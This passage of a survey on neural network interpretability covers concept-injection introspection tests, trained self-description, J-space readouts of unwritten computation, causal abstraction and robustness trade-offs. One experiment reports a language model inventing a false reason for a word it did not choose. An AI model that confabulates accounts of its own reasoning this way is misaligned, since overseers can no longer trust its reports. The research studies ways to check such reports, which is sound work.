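Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers representing the concept. He then added a multiple of this list to the activations in one layer while the model answered a different question. For example, in a layer with only two neurons, adding 2 times the concept (1, −0.3) to activations of (0.2, 0.5) would give (2.2, −0.1).

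The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the injected concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Without this last condition, the model could have inferred the injection from its own earlier output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength that Lindsey found. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a true false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely. Injecting concepts also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so its reports did depend on the injected state.

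The prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey simply asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He also warns that the model may have invented much of the detail in its successful answers, such as the claim that a thought feels intrusive.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model's reports apparently depended on its earlier activations, which is good evidence of grounding. But the claim of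 intent was false, because Lindsey had written the word. A report can depend on the right internal state and still mislead readers if someone has tampered with that state.

Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections specifically or just notice that something is unusual, since Lindsey's main test didn't separate the two. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but they often labelled these new trials as injections too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options, neither model could reliably tell the prompted trials from the injected ones.

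Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection. Their results suggest that a model that says "I detect an injected thought" may be reporting only that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models notice an anomaly but can't identify the concept. That claim is hard to reconcile with Lindsey's 20%, since he counted only answers that named the right concept. The results of random injections fit the claim better. These injections made Claude Opus 4.1 report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only at a much higher strength, and the words it named followed no pattern.

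### Training models to describe their features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used states that occur in normal operation, whereas injected concepts are artificial. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B and existing descriptions of what activates each one, such as "city names". They trained several models to produce the description when given the feature's direction as input.

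The table's first score column shows how well the descriptions of new features matched the existing ones, as judged by a language model. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which were not part of the training, predicted what would produce similar activations. Both scores are out of 100.

| Source of the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, describing itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
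| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after matching its activations to the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, and they report a similar advantage when models predict the effects of changing an activation or deleting part of the input. The advantage over Qwen and the larger Llama is clear. But Llama 3 8B described a related model's features just as well as that model described its own, and the larger Llama improved greatly once the researchers translated the activations into a form it could use. The advantage therefore seems to come from sharing an internal code, which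 two different networks can do.

The task also falls short of explaining an answer, because the researchers give the model a feature they have chosen, and it never has to identify which features produced a particular output. The reference descriptions come from automated methods, which Heap and colleagues found to score nearly as well on random networks as on trained ones.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals, in a setting where researchers can easily check which causal path a report takes. It leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

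### The part of a computation that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which representations a model can report at all. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much a small change in its activations would alter the last layer, at the same token or any later one:

J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

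Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, h_final,t′ is the list in the last layer at token t′, and E is the average over positions in 1,000 texts. Since the last layer determines the next word, J_ℓ gives a direction in layer ℓ for every word in the model's vocabulary. Activations in the direction for "soccer" make the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call any combination of a few such directions part of the J-space.

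Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space just before the model said it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model said "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then took fuller representations of concepts, made in much the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remainder succeeded in 5%. When they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

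Some of this follows from the method. Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space directions for their influence on the model's words, so the rest was always likely to have less. The tests where the model used information without being able to report it are more informative. When they asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense correctly without the word "past" appearing in the J-space. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. According to Anthropic's summary, the model can also speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the J-space. If so, even an honest model couldn't describe most of its own computation, because most of it is in a form the model can't put into words.

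The J-space can also show things that a model computes but doesn't write. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. An auditor could compare readings like these with the model's written reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses how the J-space compares with theories of human consciousness, though self-cognition doesn't require consciousness.

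### Which states models report correctly

The table sets the results against the criteria of accuracy, grounding and an advantage over an outside observer.

| What the network reports | Accuracy | Depends on the state? | Better than an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and weights in a self-explaining network | Exact for the final sum | Yes, by design | No, anyone can read them |
| Cues that influenced an answer | Mentioned in 59% of cases (DeepSeek-R1) or 7% (non-reasoning DeepSeek) | Not established | Not tested |
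| Its own behaviour, after training | Higher than a second model's | Possibly, through simulation | Yes |
| Grammar judgements and temperature | No better for itself than for other models | No evidence | No |
| Injected concepts | About 20% at the best setting (Claude Opus 4.1) | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Given features, after training | 76 out of 100 | Yes, the feature is an input | Only compared with less similar models |

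No language model in these studies has met all three criteria when explaining why it gave a particular answer to an ordinary question, which is the explanation users ask for most often. The clearest successes involve states that researchers either inserted into the model or trained it to describe.

Accurate reports about one type of internal state are also weak evidence that a model can report other types accurately. In Claude Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network when the model had to detect a thought, but just past the halfway point when it had to judge whether it had meant to say a word. Lindsey concludes that the two tasks probably rely on different mechanisms. A developer would therefore have to check each type of report separately.

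Each check requires a way to find out what the network did without relying on its report. Researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the hint, injected the concept or described the feature by another method. If a network passed, people could save a lot of work by checking a sample of its reports and trusting the rest. But they would first have to interpret part of the network themselves to establish that it was interpretable in this sense.

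## Definitions that require a match with a human or a simpler account

Some researchers define a network as interpretable if it matches something that someone already understands, either a person's own reasoning or a simpler account of the network's computation. These definitions differ mainly in whether the match must be between final answers, the steps leading to them, or the effects of interfering with those steps. By contrast, a tester can look for reliability, feature efficiency or self-cognition without saying who is supposed to understand the network.

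### Matching a person's answers and steps

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, take two systems, A and B, and define when A can understand B. For an input x, B is *δ-interpretable* by A if

dist( f_A(x), f_B(x) ) < δ

where f_A(x) and f_B(x) are the two outputs, dist measures how far apart they are, and δ is a small tolerance. Suppose a person is 95% sure that an image shows a 7, and a network gives that label a confidence of 90%. The gap is 0.05, so the network is interpretable to this person on this image with δ = 0.1, but not with δ = 0.01. The share of inputs that meet the condition, called u, turns the definition into a matter of degree.

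This condition tests only behaviour, so a network that recognised digits as well as people do would pass on nearly every image, whatever happened inside it. Pan and Zhang therefore add a stricter version for systems with visible intermediate results. Each of B's successive results must be within δ of one of A's, in the same order, but A may have extra steps in between. This means a person can understand a network that takes only some of the person's steps.

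Nobody can write down all the steps by which a person recognises a digit. Pan and Zhang point out that someone might see a 4 as an angled stroke crossed by a vertical one, or as a vertical stroke combined with a plus sign, or might recognise it without noticing any parts. Their procedure therefore relies on a user's judgement. It trains a network one layer at a time and shows the user what each neuron responds to. The user picks the neurons that seem meaningful, and the procedure freezes those and retrains the others. These steps repeat until the user has accepted every neuron or a round adds no new ones. This test is much weaker than the definition, because nobody measures how close a neuron's value is to anything in the user's mind.

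Pan and Zhang expected these networks to resist adversarial attacks, because slight changes to a few pixels hardly affect the strokes people use to recognise digits. The table shows accuracy under a multi-step attack of size ε. The coloured digits are 1s, 4s and 7s in red, green or blue.

| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Coloured, ε = 0.1 | Coloured, ε = 0.2 |
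|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 71.2% | 26.5% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 98.4% | 77.7% | 35.5% | 5.1% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| User picks the neurons | 98.4% | 79.1% | 39.2% | 6.1% | 32.1% | 3.7% |

Pan and Zhang credit interpretability for the improvement because their full procedure beat the sparsity penalty alone. But the penalty alone provided 9.0 of the 12.7 points gained on MNIST at ε = 0.2, and more than half of the gain in 12 of the 14 comparisons they report, which include a second type of attack. The user's choice of neurons may not explain the rest, because the full procedure also penalises neurons that duplicate each other. Running the procedure with randomly chosen neurons would have separated the two effects.

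A more serious problem is that the definition itself treats understanding as agreement. If a network and a doctor disagree about a scan, the network is not interpretable to the doctor on that scan, even if the doctor can follow every step and find the mistake. People often want an explanation because they disagree with the answer. Forward simulation avoids this problem because the doctor only has to predict the network's output, not agree with it.

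### Translating before or after the computation

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes a relation that allows for this, because the user's reasoning can be a hypothesis about how the network behaves. It calls the relation *inference equivariance*. A function m is interpretable to a user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

where τ translates the function's terms into the user's, and h is the user's reasoning. On the left, the function computes an answer and the user translates it. On the right, the user translates the input first and works out the answer independently.

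The paper's example is a function that takes two numbers, X₁ and X₂, and returns a third, Y. The images show only zeros and ones.

| Image | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user translates X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and Y as "is even". For the second image, the function turns (0, 0) into 1, which the user translates as "even". The user can also translate (0, 0) as "not a one, not red", conclude that the digit is a zero, and work out that it is even. Both methods give the same answer, as they do for the other two images.

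A bad translation can break the match. If the user translated both values of X₁ as "is a one", the two routes would disagree about zeros. But a match doesn't guarantee that the translation is the expected one. Suppose a network labels its concepts in Latin and uses "unum", which means "one", for zeros. Translating "unum" as "zero" makes the two routes agree, even though the label would mislead a Latin speaker. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* calls this a reasoning shortcut and says that choosing between translations that fit equally well requires additional information.

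The equation must hold for every possible input, not just the ones in a test set. An image of 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so a complete table would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

Concepts can make the table much shorter. If the answer depends on only ten yes-or-no concepts, the table from concepts to answers has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. The concepts must be sufficient, in the same sense as in the information bottleneck. Breaking the reasoning into small steps can reduce the number of rows further. If the user can combine the concepts two at a time, with a yes-or-no result at each step, nine tables of four rows are enough, or 36 rows in total.

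But these reductions apply only to the route from concepts to answers. Something still has to compute the ten concepts from 100 pixels, and checking that it recognises "red" or "round" correctly in every image would again take 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The paper's theorem about shorter checks avoids this problem by assuming that the translation is sound. In practice, researchers train concept detectors on examples that people have labelled, so the detectors may fail on other images. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* allows for partial interpretability, where the two routes agree on only some inputs.

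The paper also accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. Calling a network interpretable in this sense therefore means little until someone specifies both.

### Three premises about the user

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to turn this relation into rules for designing networks. They derive three premises from the assumption that a user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to judge how well each concept applies to an object, and limited time and computing power.

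The first is that the network and the user share the meaning of each concept, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a user rates the roundness of three objects as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a network that scores them 3, 4 and 50 matches the user's order. Scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.55 are much closer to the user's ratings but put the last two objects in the wrong order. In a small experiment, a network trained to reproduce people's ratings had the lowest average error but most often ranked objects differently from people.

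This premise fails for some models on very simple concepts. Barbiero and colleagues colored a picture of a digit in progressively stronger reds and showed the versions in pairs to Moondream2 and Qwen2, two models that process images and text. The models often picked the wrong picture as the redder one, and some answers changed when the pictures swapped places. But when the researchers ranked the pictures by comparing Moondream2's representations of them with those of reference pictures, the order was perfect. Moondream2 had encoded the amount of red but didn't use it correctly in its answers.

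The second premise is that the concepts alone determine the output. If the only concepts are roundness and smallness, turning an apple upside down changes neither, so the network's score for "apple" must stay the same. To test this near a given input, Barbiero and colleagues measure how much of the output's gradient points in directions that don't affect any concept. Suppose the network receives two numbers, its output has the gradient (3, 4), and its one concept depends only on the first number. The violation is 4² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64, on a scale from 0 (the concepts account for every small change in the output) to 1 (they account for none).

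The third premise is that the network combines concepts only in ways the user can follow, which excludes, for example, a rule with a thousand conditions. Barbiero and colleagues permit only functions that pass a given test. For a user who can handle only straight-line relationships, the function's value at any point must equal the average of its values at equal distances on either side. At c = 3, the function 2c passes because its value is 6, which is the average of 4 and 8, its values at c = 2 and c = 4. The function c² fails because its value is 9, while the average of its values at those two points, 4 and 16, is 10.

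Engineers can train the network with penalties for violating the premises, or they can build the premises into its structure. In the controlled experiments, penalties enforced the premises only approximately and only on inputs like the training data, while the structural approach enforced them on every input.

Barbiero and colleagues applied the second premise to language models. They treated Qwen2.5's chain of thought as its set of concepts, found violations above 0.8, and concluded that the model's next word is largely independent of the information in its reasoning. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the test covers only very small changes in the numbers inside the network. Replacing whole words in the reasoning, as in the experiments that insert mistakes, could still change the answer.

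Steerling-8B, the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did much better. It has about 33,000 concepts that its designers defined in advance and another 101,000 that it learned without such guidance. The violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 of the predefined concepts, which is still too many for a person to inspect for each word. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the model's internal state depended on exactly those 16, but its predictions got worse.

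### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The most ambitious claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. But its own theory seems to show that the trade-off is real for any fixed set of concepts:

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;Z)

Here Y is the correct answer, Ŷ is the prediction of a network that satisfies the premises, C is the list of concepts and Z is the input. Processing can't add information about the answer, so if the input contains useful information that no concept captures, a network that satisfies the second premise can't use it.

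Barbiero and colleagues get around this limit with a residual, an unrestricted component that supplies what the concepts leave out. In the simplest version,

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

where F is the interpretable part and r is the residual. Training lets r correct F's errors but doesn't let r influence F, so someone who switches off the residual gets the same interpretable model that would have resulted from training F alone. They call this isolation. They also want consistency, which means that changing a concept has the same effect on the whole model's score as on F's.

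They tested the approach on small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The concepts-only model had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the version with an isolated residual did best among the interpretable models. When the researchers switched off that residual, perplexity returned to about the level of the concepts-only model.

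These results don't support the paper's statement that its models match ordinary ones without any compromise on interpretability. The interpretable models closed most of the gap but not all of it, and the best of them was also larger, with 6.02 million parameters to the ordinary model's 4.21 million (both counts include some numbers that training doesn't change). More importantly, the accuracy comes from information outside the concepts, so the full model's output no longer satisfies the second premise.

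Suppose F gives "apple" a score of 2 because an object is round and small, but r contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network rejects "apple". The concepts explain the 2 but not why the network rejected "apple".

Consistency still lets the user predict the effect of changing a concept, even if they cannot predict the output itself. If removing "round" lowers F's score by 0.5, it also lowers the total by 0.5. In the experiment, changing concepts had about twice as much effect on the next word in the model with an isolated residual as in one with an unrestricted residual. A good residual design can therefore reduce what users lose when they need accuracy. To eliminate the trade-off, designers would need concepts that capture everything the task requires and are few enough for the user to follow.

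### Matching under interventions

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler account of its computation instead of with a person's answers. Geiger and others set out the theory in 2025. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the account as a short list of variables with rules for how each depends on earlier ones. An alignment map assigns parts of the network to these variables and must preserve the causal relations between them.

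One possible account of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, is that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. The outputs alone can't confirm this, since a network that added b and c first would give the same totals. To test the account, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations thought to hold s with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the account is right, s is now 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. A network that never computes a + b should fail this test. Gurnee and colleagues used the same idea in the experiment where they swapped "soccer" for "rugby".

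How much we can learn from the comparison depends on the alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted, in which case we learn nothing about the network from causal abstraction.

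As a simplified example, suppose a network's first layer just copies an image of a digit, and someone claims that this layer already computes whether the digit is even. A powerful enough map could contain its own digit recogniser, which would classify the copied pixels as "even" or "odd". To change the variable from "odd" to "even", the map would replace the pixels with those of an even digit. Later layers would process the new image as usual and the output would change as predicted, even though the map, rather than the first layer, had computed whether the digit was even.

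Limiting researchers to linear maps prevents this trick, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly not linear. It also reports that nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. For now, a linear map seems a sensible default for language models, as long as researchers present it as an assumption and don't draw strong conclusions from a failed match.

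Even a strict match doesn't guarantee understanding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. It also cites work by Méloux and others showing that one circuit can fit several accounts and one account can fit several circuits. So a definition based on causal abstraction also has to require that the account be simple enough for its user. A researcher who finds an account that fits should also check whether another fits equally well.

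### When two networks share an interpretation

Because an account and a circuit don't determine each other uniquely, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares the whole families of networks that implement each interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They are approximately equivalent if the largest distance from any network in either family to the nearest network in the other is less than ε. If one family had members at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the other at 2, 3 and 5, the largest such distance would be 2, from 5 to 3.

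The paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity, which doesn't require anyone to state the interpretation. For each of two networks, researchers make variants by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They check whether each network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

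The method worked well on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers designed six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour was nearly the same. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

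They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. At least on this task, a researcher could therefore study Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large.

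This could save a lot of work, but it shows only that two networks work alike, not that anyone can understand either of them. The method also requires some interpretation, because researchers have to know which parts of a language model don't matter for the task before they can make variants. The objection to causal abstraction applies here too. The paper acknowledges that if every alignment map is allowed, every circuit counts as implementing a trivial account, so its definition of equivalence depends on limiting which maps are allowed.

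### Reliability, efficiency and self-cognition as parts of a match

The three premises partly match the three original definitions if the second premise is read as reliability and the third as feature efficiency. This reading is an interpretation, not a published result.

The second premise resembles reliability, since both require the output to stay the same under certain changes. The calculation that measures violations is the same one used for Srinivas and colleagues' robustness off the data manifold, except that the directions that change concepts replace the surface of plausible images. But the second premise permits any change in the output that comes from a change in the concepts. If an attacker alters a few pixels so that the network's score for "round" drops sharply, the network can stop classifying the image as an apple without violating the premise.

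Adding the first premise closes most of this gap, provided it holds for every possible image. Suppose a person judges an apple to be rounder than one object and less round than another, and an invisible change to the image doesn't alter that judgement. The network must then still score the altered apple's roundness between those of the other two objects, so the score can't collapse. Reliability therefore seems to follow if the network's concepts completely match a person's in meaning and its predictions depend only on those concepts. However, nobody can check the first premise on every image, and even a perfect match with a person doesn't make the network right. If a user mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, a network that matches the user's judgement may make the same dangerous mistake.

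The third premise is less closely linked to feature efficiency. A network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present uses only two features but fails the straight-line test. Conversely, all the interpretable language models in Barbiero and colleagues' experiment satisfy their version of the third premise because they combine concepts linearly. Yet a table linking 623 concepts to 2,000 tokens has about 1.2 million weights, which also suggests that a straight-line test is too lenient to represent a human user's limits.

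Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one possible constraint that is useful for only some users. They say that sparse autoencoders and the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues fail all three premises, since neither method controls what the parts of a network mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives efficiency a clearer role, because fewer concepts and smaller steps make the match easier to check. On either account, efficiency helps a particular user but doesn't make a network interpretable by itself.

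Self-cognition has no clear counterpart among these definitions. Pan and Zhang's definition can compare the network's confidence with the user's, but not with the error rate. If a user is 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% confidence would fail at δ = 0.1. The first premise ignores the size of scores, and Barbiero and colleagues describe that size as an arbitrary convention that may still be useful for calibration.

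Their test of chains of thought comes closest to covering self-reports, but the second premise requires the answer to depend on the report, while introspection requires the report to depend on the state it describes. A model could correctly describe a computation that had already finished, and changing the description would then have no effect on the answer.

Researchers can use causal abstraction to check a model's description of its own computation. If the description is that the model added a and b before adding c, they can test it by replacing the activations that should hold a + b. The same test works for a description proposed by a person.

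## Whether meeting one definition means meeting another

Engineers can test whether a network's predictions are robust, whether it uses few features and whether its confidence is accurate. They could skip some of these tests if passing one meant passing another. That might be true because one property logically implies the other, or because the same training method produces both. Two properties might also just happen to occur together in the networks people have tested.

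### Accurate and well calibrated, but easy to fool

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other inputs are weak, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With η = 0.1, a weak input has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

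The average of 900 weak inputs has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean toward the wrong label, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

This classifier can also state its confidence accurately. If the average is m, the probability that the label is 1 is

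1 / (1 + exp(−180m))

where 180 is 2 × 0.1 × 900. A typical average of 0.1 gives a confidence above 99.99%, while an average of 0.01 gives only 86%. The confidence is perfectly calibrated because it is the true probability of the label given the average. It also separates right answers from wrong ones. If the classifier declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 99%, it would still answer 98.7% of the time and be wrong only about once in 12,000 answers.

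If an attacker shifts every weak input by 0.2 toward the wrong label, the mean of their average moves from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, even though the shift is only a fifth of each input's standard deviation. Accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%, while typical confidence stays above 99.99%. Good calibration on ordinary data therefore doesn't imply reliability. A classifier that uses only the strong input stays at 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.2 can't change the sign of 1 or −1.

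Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off on their data. If the strong input is right with probability p and the classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

This is because the strong input is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these cases wrong, so in the rest it must follow the weak inputs instead of the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak inputs in a normal case, the result looks exactly like one of these exceptions but has the opposite label. The classifier then follows the weak inputs even though the strong one is right. Under attack, it can classify at most a fifth of the other 95% of cases correctly, which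 is 19% of all cases. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data's distribution.

### No two properties guarantee the third

A few variations on this example separate all three properties. In the table, the attacker can shift every input by up to 0.2.

| Classifier | Inputs used | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stated confidence |
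|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 900 weak inputs | 900 | 99.87% | 0.13% | Accurate |
| One input that is always 0.1 times the label | 1 | 100% | 0% | Accurate (100%) |
| Majority vote of 901 inputs of size 1, each right 60% of the time | 901 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Accurate |
| The strong input alone, with a stated confidence of 100% | 1 | 95% | 95% | Too high |

The classifier in the second row is efficient and calibrated, but a shift of 0.2 always reverses its answer. The majority vote is robust because it counts only the sign of each input, which the attacker can't change, but it needs hundreds of inputs. The classifier that uses only the strong input is robust and efficient, but its stated confidence is wrong. Lowering that confidence to 95% would make it calibrated but no more informative, as with the network that gave every answer a confidence of 69%.

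So even two of the properties together don't imply the third. But a classifier can have all three, for example if it predicts from a single input that always equals the label and states 100% confidence.

Self-cognition in the more demanding sense doesn't imply reliability either. The first classifier could correctly report its computation by printing its average next to each answer, and it would be just as easy to fool. Anyone who knows the rule behind one of these classifiers can also predict what it will do under attack, so a fragile classifier isn't necessarily hard to understand.

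### Robust training and sparser attributions

In real networks, adversarial training often makes attributions sparser as well as making predictions more robust. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain this for networks with a single layer. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its loss is g(−y(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)) for some function g that never decreases. The worst attack shifts each input by ε in whichever direction hurts most, so the loss becomes

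g( ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) )

The first term acts as a penalty on every weight. The strength of input i is the average of y·xᵢ. Chalasani and colleagues prove that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of inputs whose strength is below ε. In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak inputs have a strength of 0.1 and the strong input has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With ε = 0.2, training pushes the weak inputs' weights towards zero while the strong input's weight can still grow, which makes the classifier both robust and sparse.

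Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, which robust training ignored. The effect also worked in the other direction for these simple models, since ordinary training produced a robust classifier when they gave it only the more strongly related pixels.

Chalasani and colleagues then tested deep networks on images and single-layer models on tabular data. They measured the sparsity of integrated-gradients attributions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are the same size and close to 1 when a few scores dominate. For comparison, they trained models with a standard penalty on the size of the weights. The table shows changes relative to ordinary training.

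| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam emails (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On tabular data, the weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training at making attributions sparse. It had much less effect in deep networks, so the sparser attributions that adversarial training produces there don't seem to come simply from sparser weights. A sparse attribution map is also weaker evidence of efficiency than it looks, because the size of a pixel's integrated-gradients score can be a poor guide to how much that pixel affects the output.

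Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer and two labels in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study a close variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. As the attacks get smaller, this penalty approaches the average size of the input gradient, and the type of attack determines how to measure that size. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can change the output by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the attacker is instead limited to changes of Euclidean length ε, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces that sum.

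For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 5, but their entries sum to 7 and 5. Training against per-pixel attacks therefore favours the second gradient, which is nonzero at only one pixel, while training against Euclidean attacks favours neither.

Lunk and colleagues measured the accuracy, robustness and gradient sparsity of the same deep networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against weak per-pixel attacks made the gradients sparser even when it hardly reduced accuracy. In a separate comparison, training against Euclidean attacks did not increase sparsity, as the theory predicts. The sparser gradients therefore seem to come from the type of attack used in training, not from robustness in general. The proof doesn't cover the original form of adversarial training or networks this deep, but the experiments suggest the explanation applies more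 widely.

Reliable predictions and reliable explanations are also linked most tightly in single-layer networks. Chalasani and colleagues add a penalty for unstable explanations to the ordinary loss. For each example, they consider every allowed change and use integrated gradients to divide the resulting change in loss among the input features. The penalty is the largest sum of the absolute values of these scores that any allowed change can produce. They prove that, for these networks, the penalised loss equals the adversarial loss. The two are equal because the worst attack changes each feature in a way that raises the loss, so the scores all have the same sign and add up to the total increase in loss.

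Noack et al. and Boopathy et al. found related effects in deep networks, where the link is looser. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training typically makes saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changes. But it also finds that the maps can change noticeably under alterations that leave the prediction the same, so a robust prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Adding a component that smooths the network's internal feature maps made explanations more stable while keeping most of the robustness and sparsity, and people rated these explanations more highly.

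### Overlapping features and adversarial attacks

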